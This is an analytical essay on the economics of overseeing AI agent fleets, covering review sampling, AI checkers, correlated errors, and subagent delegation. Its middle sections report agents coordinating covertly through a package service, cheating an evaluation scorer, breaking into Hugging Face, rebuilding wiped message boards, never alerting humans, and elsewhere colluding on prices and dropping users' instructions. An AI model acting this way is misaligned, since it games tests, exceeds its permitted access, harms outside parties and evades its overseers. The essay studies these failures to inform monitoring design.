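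Reviewers need not choose actions at random. If only a tenth of the 3 million actions could do serious harm, and managers correctly identify that tenth beforehand, the same 200,000 checks cover two-thirds of it. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) describes how Anthropic first reviewed 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and missed an incident in which a version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had collected credentials from other organisations' systems. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found it. Spending one minute on each of those transcripts would take a person about 4,000 working years, so a search on that scale has to be automated.

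### What has happened to review in software

The supervision of AI work is easiest to measure in software, because programmers submit their changes as pull requests, proposed edits that normally wait for a colleague's approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend. After allowing for this, the paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.46. The larger figure matters more for supervision, because a pull request needs review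 whatever caused it.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company handled the extra load mostly with automation. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. If the 89% figure covers the same months of early 2025 as the baseline for volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

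Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and authors were about as likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix as with a new feature. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary for catching routine errors, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and the long-run condition of the code. The reversal rate is a particularly weak guide to safety because developers reverse a change after noticing something wrong with it, so a security hole that nobody has found does not affect the rate.

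Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though part of it predates agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations that publish AI software. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no traces of AI, and this rate held steady throughout the period. For contributors whom the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of the gap reflects who they are and how they worked. For AI-assisted pull requests in general, the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference vanished once the analysis weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.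 About two-thirds of these AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors with little ownership of the code, who got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members did. Neither study shows that the unreviewed changes were harmful.

A company can also keep its human steps and accept less output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity rose by as much as 180% with the most autonomous tools. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the gain was only 50% for projects and 30% for releases, and app stores gained new apps without a matching rise in downloads. Quartz (2026) puts the rise in releases at 20%. On either figure, most of the extra code did not become extra software that people could use.

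Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how readily one can replace the other. At 0.25, a 1% fall in the relative price of AI effort raises the ratio of AI to human effort by only a quarter of 1%. To see what that implies, suppose that output depends equally on both and combine them in the standard formula for a constant elasticity:

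*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by 24%, while raising it without limit increases output by 26%. Once people are the bottleneck, more agents add almost nothing until an organization hires more people or changes the work so that it needs fewer. Demirer recommends moving staff to the later stages, where human steps hold up the work.

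The bottleneck includes testing, polishing and launching as well as checking, so the study does not isolate the cost of supervision. It also does not measure whether the released software was safe. It does show that requiring human approval can have a cost that no control budget will record, because a company may never release some of its software. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by the summer of 2026.

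All this evidence comes from software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That makes it a sensible place to look, but it is probably also relatively easy to supervise. Programmers can run automatic tests on a change and can usually undo it, whereas a bank cannot always recover a payment and a company cannot unsend a letter.

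### Checkers that operators can copy

The main reply to premise 2 is that whoever can copy the agent can also copy an AI checker. If one checker can follow ten agents, a hundred thousand agents need ten thousand checkers, which the operator can make by copying a file, without recruiting or training anyone. Checking then takes a fixed share of compute. The total grows with the fleet, but so does the work the fleet does, and cheaper chips make both the checker and the agent cheaper to run.

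Anthropic's practice indicates how much human time screening agents' actions can save. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on its main internal platform in August 2026, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports. Anthropic said that it screened every action before the agent carried it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is over 1,000 decisions per agent per day, but only about 690 blocked decisions a day across the platform. Four reviewers checking 200 each a day could check them all.

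The human workload therefore depends heavily on how often the checker flags a decision. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes another Anthropic system, which reviews certain records afterwards and flags one to two cases per thousand. If that rate applied to all billion decisions, it would produce one to two million flags a month, enough to occupy 230 to 450 full-time reviewers.

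Anthropic's figures alone are weak evidence about safety. A screening system may block few actions because the agents behave well or because it fails to recognise bad actions. Anthropic also produced the figures itself. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable measures of how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag behaviour. These measures would make companies' spending easier to compare, but would not show how many bad acts the systems missed.

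Suppose the 30,000 agents in the earlier example cost $42 a day each, or $1.26 million a day in total, and human reviewers work eight hours a day at $30 an hour. Suppose also that an AI checker uses a tenth as much compute as the agents, flags half of all grave acts, and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions. Finally, assume the reviewers read every flag and always judge it correctly.

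| Arrangement | Cost per day | Share of the agents' running cost | Chance of catching one grave act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every action | $3.6 million | 286% | 100% |
| People check 200,000 actions | $240,000 | 19% | 6.7% |
| AI checks every action, people read its flags | About $130,000 | 10% | 50% |

Even a mediocre checker does better than the human sample here, at about half the price. The operator still has to pay people, because 3,000 false alarms a day keep 15 reviewers busy, and ten times as many agents would need 150. To keep the same number of reviewers, the operator would have to cut the checker's false-alarm rate in proportion to the fleet's growth.

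This result depends heavily on the invented 10%, and there is little evidence on the real share. The checker can be cheap to run, since providers commonly charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes, but it becomes expensive if it has to reason at length about each action. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and 12% in the research that AI itself carried out. Safety work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, so neither figure measures the cost of checking agents. The Business Times adds that Anthropic called the figures conservative, because it counted as capability work any compute that served safety and capability equally.

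Whether the share stays fixed depends on how capable the checker has to be. Some work is easier to check than to do. A program, for example, either passes a good test or fails it. But judging whether an agent has drawn the right conclusion from months of research may take as much skill as the research did. Ray finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best worker agents, which in practice would mean using an expensive model to check an expensive model. If the checker had to use as much compute as the agent, control would double the compute bill, but the cost of control would rise no faster than the fleet. The argument's conclusion holds only if the share rises as agents improve, say from 10% to 30% to 100%. That could happen if agents take on work that is harder to verify, but it might not if developers make models cheaper to run and checkers benefit as much as agents.

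A checker also makes different mistakes from people who read a sample. People who read a random 6.7% of actions miss most faults, but will probably soon find one that keeps recurring. A checker that cannot recognise some kind of fault may pass it all 50 times, and if it is a copy of the agent's model, it may share the agent's blind spots. The two methods therefore complement each other. In the example, using both would cost 29% of what the agents cost to run, much less than having people read everything.

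The human sample can also help estimate how often the checker misses faults, within limits. Suppose reviewers reread 200,000 of the actions that the checker passed in a day and find nothing wrong. They can then be 95% confident that the rate of missed faults is below about 3 in 200,000, or three divided by the sample size. Across 3 million actions, that still allows up to 45 missed faults a day. After a hundred days with no faults found, the limit would fall to about one missed fault every two days. But the results can be combined only while the agents and the checker stay the same, so a developer that replaces its models every few months has to start again each time.

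Alchian and Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor, and answered that the monitor should be an owner, who keeps the surplus and so loses money by supervising badly. An AI checker owns nothing, so this incentive falls to the company that runs it. The incentive works for losses the company bears itself, such as a day's wasted work or a corrupted database, but works poorly when an agent damages somebody else's systems, as happened when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package and outside owners had to clean up after it. Unless the law makes the company pay for that damage, it has reason to do only the checking that protects its own business, even where checking that also protects outsiders would take just a few per cent more compute.

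## Faults and coordination among copies of one model

Premise 3 makes two separate claims, that copies of one model fail in the same ways and that they can act together. All copies run from the same weights, so they can share a flaw, called a common fault, without any contact between them. Coordination requires one copy's behaviour to affect another's, and it may involve no fault at all, as when an operator tells ten agents to divide up a job. Cutting the links between copies hinders coordination but does not remove a common fault.

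### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 copies fail on a typical day, more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500, and the chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If a single cause produces every failure, the average is still 10 failures a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

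Failures with a shared cause are harder to staff for than independent ones. If each failure takes an hour to fix, staff with 20 spare hours a day can handle nearly any day of independent failures. When failures share a cause, the same staff have none to fix for months and then face 1,000 hours of work, which would take them 50 days. The company can pay for spare capacity it rarely uses, or accept that a rare bad day will overwhelm its staff.

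Even a small shared risk can make every copy fail at once. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause while the rest is independent. The fleet averages about 10 failures a day, but roughly once in three years every copy fails on the same day. An operator who watched the fleet for six months would probably see only ordinary days, with about nine failures each, and could easily conclude that the copies fail independently.

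Checkers have the same problem. Three independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority only when at least two of them err, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the operator has paid for three checkers and got the reliability of one. If half of each checker's errors come from a shared cause, the majority errs about 5.8% of the time, and no number of extra checkers of the same kind will bring that below 5%.

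Sharing weights does not settle which of these cases applies. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies with identical instructions can give different answers, but they have the same probability of failing in a given situation. If that probability is *p*(*x*) for situation *x*, the probability that two copies facing the same situation both fail is the average of *p*(*x*)² over all situations. For example, suppose three models each fail 1% of the time overall. If the first fails 1% of the time in every situation, two copies both fail 0.01% of the time, the same as for independent failures. If the second always fails in 1% of situations and never in the rest, both copies fail 1% of the time. If the third fails half the time in 2% of situations and never in the rest, both copies fail 0.5% of the time, and once one copy has failed, a second copy in the same situation has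 a 50% chance of failing too.

All three models would show a 1% failure rate on a test that reports only the average. To tell them apart, a tester has to run each situation several times and check whether the failures cluster in some of them. This costs little when copies are cheap to run.

### How alike the errors are

Most measurements compare different models, so they probably understate how alike the errors of true copies are. They are still relevant to anyone who hopes to get independent checks by using a different model.

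*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed all 2,485 pairs among 71 models, using results from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time at the baseline of the paper's regression. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models agreeing more often on their wrong answers. An operator who replaces a weak checker with a strong one may therefore get fewer errors overall but more overlap among those that remain.

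The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark on the Colombian legal system. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, would have reached 99.6% by majority vote.

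Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If an exam question has a very tempting wrong answer, or a mistake in the answer key, unrelated models will choose the same option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this. Two models each answer a question several times, and the measure pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

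For example, suppose that two models each answer a question five times, that one is wrong twice and the other three times, and that they always choose the same wrong option. Of the 25 pairings, 6 have both models wrong and 6 have both right, so the measure is 6 of the 19 pairings with at least one model wrong, or 32%. To interpret this figure, the paper measures how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer as each other when they get that question wrong. If they do so 60% of the time, the expected figure is 60% of 32%, or 19%, and only the excess over 19% suggests a resemblance specific to these two models.

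The practical danger is that people may mistake agreement for confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined a model's agreement with itself and agreement between different models, both of which people use to judge whether an answer is reliable. On 46 hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude gave some of the same wrong answers with high average confidence, about 0.85 and 0.78 respectively. On six of the questions, all four models tested were wrong. The sample is small, and the paper calls the comparison exploratory, since one of its tests used only 12 questions that both models got wrong and was not statistically significant.

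Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents built on the same model as "low variance". In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a game, and 18 of them created a code branch with exactly the same name. The other 12 picked another name, so the copies did not behave identically, but few groups of 30 programmers would agree so closely without talking. Agents in a fiction workshop, given no guidance on subject, also repeatedly chose the same title for their first story.

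A choice that is harmless for one agent can become a fault when every agent makes it. Anthropic had agents manage jobs in a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Checking often is sensible for a single agent, so a test of one agent would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its models.

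### What sameness saves

The same property lowers the cost of control. By the rule already used for missed faults, 3,000 varied trials without a failure put a model's failure rate below about one in a thousand, and this result applies to every copy working under the same conditions. A thousand separately trained models would need three million trials for the same assurance. A correction to the weights also reaches every copy the developer runs, whereas retraining one employee improves only that employee.

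Records also make faults less expensive to correct. An operator can keep the full text that an instance received, give it to a hundred fresh copies, and count how often the fault recurs, which accident investigators cannot do with a tired pilot. The operator can then repeat the test after a fix.

These savings depend on the copies working under the same conditions, because a model's fault rate can vary greatly with its harness and instructions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during cybersecurity evaluations. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the company's production harness and instructions instead of the lighter ones it uses for research. A developer that tests only the finished product therefore learns little about how the same model behaves in a research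 sandbox, where the incident began.

Differences in tools have a similar effect, because testing an agent without internet access does not reveal what it would do online. Memory is harder to deal with, because two instances that start out alike will diverge as they collect different notes, and after a month neither is quite the system that the laboratory tested. The number of models *M* in the earlier formula should therefore count distinct configurations. A company that puts one model into 40 products has to correct only one set of weights but has to test something closer to 40 systems.

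Even a correction at the source requires the developer to know where all the versions are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the model family behind the incident by 23 July, and then found and stopped one more low-traffic version on 29 July. Shutting a model down also makes its failures harder to reproduce. METR could not run the main model involved when it investigated, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

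Records help only if somebody searches all of them. Anthropic explains that the incident its first scan missed was in a set of transcripts the scan had skipped.

### How copies came to act together at OpenAI

The fullest evidence of coordination comes from two accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which were published on the same day in August. Two METR staff members wrote the METR report with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days on OpenAI's premises.

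OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but all could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

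Agents had begun leaving messages before the test. In May, during training, agents that lacked a file they needed started leaving notes for other agents on the package service. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes this behaviour carried over to improvised channels and that training then reinforced it. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

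On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. METR found that by 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed conventions for sharing files and reserving shared resources. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they eventually developed a way to sign messages. Some took on coordinating roles and assigned work.

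Most of this effort went into cheating the test. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without performing the attack. They held back from submitting it because the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would examine their records and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it. This looks like a common fault inside a coordinated effort. Agents with the same weights read the same paper and reached the same wrong conclusion. Contact between copies can correct an error if one of them knows better, but here agents used the message board to pass the error on to newcomers.

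The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working credentials left exposed online and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents gained access to Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

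METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several reasons). Several agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help others. In one exchange, an agent pressed a reluctant volunteer to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had no chance of scoring anyway and that the information could "save hundreds".

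Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. An operator relying on some copies to report the others would have received no warning.

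### Warnings, detection and later corrections

The warnings that OpenAI did get came from its own monitoring, over about eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents using the package service as a message board, and advise that the test can continue |
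| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic takes the service down, and staff find that agents had gained administrator access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a fresh installation of the service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
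| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and running of the main model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the importance of the communication between agents. That is a believable mistake for people used to judging systems one at a time. Each note on the board was a small oddity, but the agents could use one another's discoveries in dangerous ways. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

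Monitoring a handful of shared services for coordination costs far less than monitoring every link between agents, and the cost does not have to rise with the number of agents. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, yet OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package service passed through the one area that METR examined. Such monitoring would still miss some communication, because the agents kept finding other places to exchange messages. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had built two new ones by the end of 8 July. During the clean-up, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

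The public account changed as the investigations went on. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July and added dated updates afterwards. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for test answers and perhaps not seeing this as cheating. METR's August findings revise both points. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended, and most seem to have cared more about how the scorer worked than about the answers. OpenAI's report still describes them as trying to find solutions, and METR concedes that the two motives are often hard to separate.

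METR's evidence has a weakness related to common faults. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had AI agents analyse them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. These analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised a deceptive code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the analysts lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. People could check only a sample of the analysts' work.

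### How much the shared weights explain

The other 95% of the agents ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. This training suggests that the instances were all inclined to look for one another and to cooperate once they met. That would explain why so many agents understood terse messages immediately and began helping strangers with little deliberation.

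Shared weights cannot fully explain the cooperation. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so if the true figure was 20,000 or more, at most 6% of them joined the board. Agents with harder tasks and larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined despite having different weights, so agents did not have to be copies of one another to cooperate. On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI could correct or delete a set of weights, but material in shared storage remained available to later models.

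The agents also had little reason to compete, because a method of cheating the scorer would have worked for all of them and one agent's success took nothing from another. Anthropic's August study tested what happens when copies have conflicting instructions. It told three instances of the same model to rewrite one piece of software in a new programming language, but assigned each a different language and told none of them about the others. The researchers watched each run for up to four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

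Copies of every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they fought by locking one another's accounts, writing programs that kept shutting down rivals' work, and disguising their code as another agent's. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent first locked the others out and then relented.

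Copies of one model can therefore have different aims. Their shared weights make them likely to interpret a situation the same way and choose the same methods, but their aims come mostly from their instructions and what they learn while working. In July, similar agents with compatible tasks pooled their efforts. In Anthropic's experiment, equally similar agents used much the same abilities against each other. However, training can also instil something close to an aim, such as the willingness of OpenAI's agents to sacrifice their own scores for the group.

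Copies that share an aim do not automatically cooperate. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a game together. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Agents on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by rarely editing one another's files. In a separate experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when the decisive facts were spread among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

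Operators still have reasons to want better coordination. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in open-source software, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much text. About half of the 266 were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common. A company that banned all contact between its agents would lose some useful work, and the loss may grow as models improve.

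One cheap form of control would be to have one copy do the work and another look for faults in it. The fights in Anthropic's experiment suggest that a copy will not be lenient with another merely because they share weights. But in a pricing game in the same study, three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, were agreeing on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The truces raise a similar worry. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest. A copy told to police another might also reach an agreement with it, so the operator would still have to pay for a check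 that does not depend on either copy.

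## Agents that create and direct other agents

The agents that shared a message board at OpenAI in July 2026 found one another without permission, but ordinary products are now designed to let an agent start others. A person gives one agent a task, and several others may do most of it. Premise 4 is that this weakens people's direction of the work. How much depends on what the agents pass to one another and on how many of them stand between the person and the work.

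### How one agent starts another

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent that the user talks to acts as an orchestrator, dividing a job into parts and assigning them to subagents. According to Anthropic's manual, the orchestrator compares the user's request with a short description of each available subagent and delegates when one fits. A user can require a particular subagent, but the orchestrator still writes the task that the subagent receives.

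The subagent works in its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. This window contains the subagent's standing instructions, the task, and basic facts such as which folder to work in, but not the user's conversation with the orchestrator. Most subagents also load the project's instruction files, but the built-in ones for exploring and planning skip them to keep research fast and cheap. A user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the orchestrator by default, though the user or the orchestrator can choose a cheaper one.

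The subagent inherits most of the orchestrator's tools, but not the one for asking the user questions, so it can't check directly what the user meant. It also inherits the orchestrator's permission settings unless its definition changes them. If it needs approval for an action, the request appears in the main conversation with the subagent's name on it. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, the main agent gets that permission too. When the subagent finishes, it returns a summary, which the orchestrator uses to continue the job or write its answer. Subagents can start their own subagents, down to a fixed depth.

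Willison (2026) calls the arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, very similar. According to OpenAI's September 2026 documentation, Codex starts subagents when the user asks for them or when a project's instruction file calls for delegation. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, described a stricter default in June, under which instruction files could not trigger delegation and the user had to ask each time. If his description was correct, OpenAI loosened that default in less than three months.

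Suppose a developer asks an orchestrator to repair a failing payment test without changing the interface that other programs use. The orchestrator delegates the repair but leaves out the condition about the interface. The subagent changes the interface and correctly reports that the test passes. In the main conversation, the developer sees that the orchestrator delegated the task, along with the subagent's name, a short task description, any requests for approval, and the orchestrator's account of the result. The developer doesn't see whether the orchestrator passed on the condition, which commands the subagent ran, or what the subagent tried and abandoned.

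Most of that information still exists, since both products let users open and read a subagent's record. But the developer has to suspect a problem and then spend time reading the record, and a job with five subagents produces five more records. Reviewers of large fleets face the same difficulty, but here the developer may not realise there is anything to review.

The orchestrator has a similar difficulty. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a programming session in which he ran four subagents at once. Twice, when the orchestrator checked on their progress, its tool fetched a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long. The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later step. Garg thinks the main benefit of subagents is that they keep such material away from the orchestrator, so supervising them closely would remove much of the reason for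 having them. He drew this from a few sessions and did not measure how much the transcripts harmed the later work.

### Control loss through layers

Economists met the same problem in large companies. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms cannot grow without limit because managers lose some control at every layer. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is the same at every layer and no layer repairs the errors of the one above, the fraction that survives *h* handoffs is

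*A* = *a*^*h*

If each handoff preserves 95% of the original intention (*a* = 95%), 90% remains after two handoffs and 81% after four. If reports lose as much on the way back up, round-trip fidelity for a person four layers above the work is about 66%.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's point that this loss occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want. He based it partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, 18 people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl ended up as a recognisable cat.

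Williamson's model implies that cheaper agents can make it worthwhile for an operator to accept less control, an effect that would have been weaker in his firms because employees are costly. Suppose each agent in the bottom layer does work worth $1 if it does exactly what the person at the top wanted, and proportionately less if it does not. Each agent above the bottom layer directs six subordinates, each handoff preserves 80% of the intention, and every agent costs 50 cents to run. The most profitable arrangement has two layers below the orchestrator. Its 36 workers produce $23.04 of value and all 43 agents cost $21.50, while a third layer would lose money. If the cost of an agent falls to 25 cents, the most profitable arrangement has five layers and 7,776 workers, who carry out only 33% of what the person wanted. The example treats misdirected work as worthless, however, and if some of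 it does damage, the best arrangement has fewer layers.

Calvo and Wellisz disputed the view that control loss limits the size of firms. They argued that the height of a hierarchy sets no limit if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider this defensible only with strong extra assumptions and say that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz are right, their argument helps little here, because unpredictable monitoring makes people work harder but doesn't help them understand a garbled instruction.

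A better objection is that software can copy text exactly. Bartlett's subjects had to remember the story, but an operator can give every agent the user's original request word for word. An agent four layers down might still misread it, but it would not inherit three earlier misreadings. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a separate classifier reviews a subagent's work and final report before the orchestrator receives them, which may stop some errors. Testing the finished product against the original request catches others. Any of these measures violates Williamson's assumption that nothing repairs the errors, so 81% is too pessimistic for the same fidelity per handoff.

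The original request does not tell a subagent which part of the job to do, so the orchestrator still has to divide the work well. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early research tool whose orchestrator gave brief instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Operators can thus make a handoff more accurate by using more tokens for the instructions.

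Stored records also make agents different from the firms in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's theory. They call an organisation uncontrollable once its head lacks the information to work out what is wrong, and their simulations suggest that every hierarchy eventually reaches that point. An operator with complete transcripts can usually find out what is wrong, if somebody looks before the damage is done. Premise 4 is therefore right about what happens by default, but with one layer of subagents the loss is modest, and an operator can reduce it at moderate expense. The loss becomes serious when agents build several layers and nobody checks the result against the request.

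### What delegation costs and gains

Delegation can also multiply the number of agents a single request starts. If an orchestrator starts six subagents, each of those starts six, and each of those starts six more, the total is 6 + 36 + 216 = 258. With a limit of one level, the total is six. Kno2gether, a third-party guide from June 2026, reports that Claude Code allows five levels and that users cannot change this. Five levels of six would total 9,330 agents. These totals are what the depth limits permit, and neither product would normally get near them.

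In Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research tool, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chat conversations, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The multi-agent systems therefore used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent. The often-repeated 15-fold figure overstates how many tokens delegation adds, because much of the increase comes from using an agent at all. The money cost may have risen by less than token use, since the subagents could run on a cheaper model than the orchestrator.

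In Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. When the task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent failed after a slow series of searches. Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

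Some of that gain may come from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% figure compares a team with an agent that presumably used far fewer tokens, so it does not show how much a team would gain over an agent that used the same number. All these figures come from one company's measurements of its own product, on models it has since replaced several times.

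Anthropic also reports that delegation suits broad questions that divide into independent parts, but works badly when every agent needs the same context or when the parts depend on one another. In 2025 it put most coding in the second group. In early versions of the tool, agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources, and distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic then added rules about effort to the orchestrator's instructions, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

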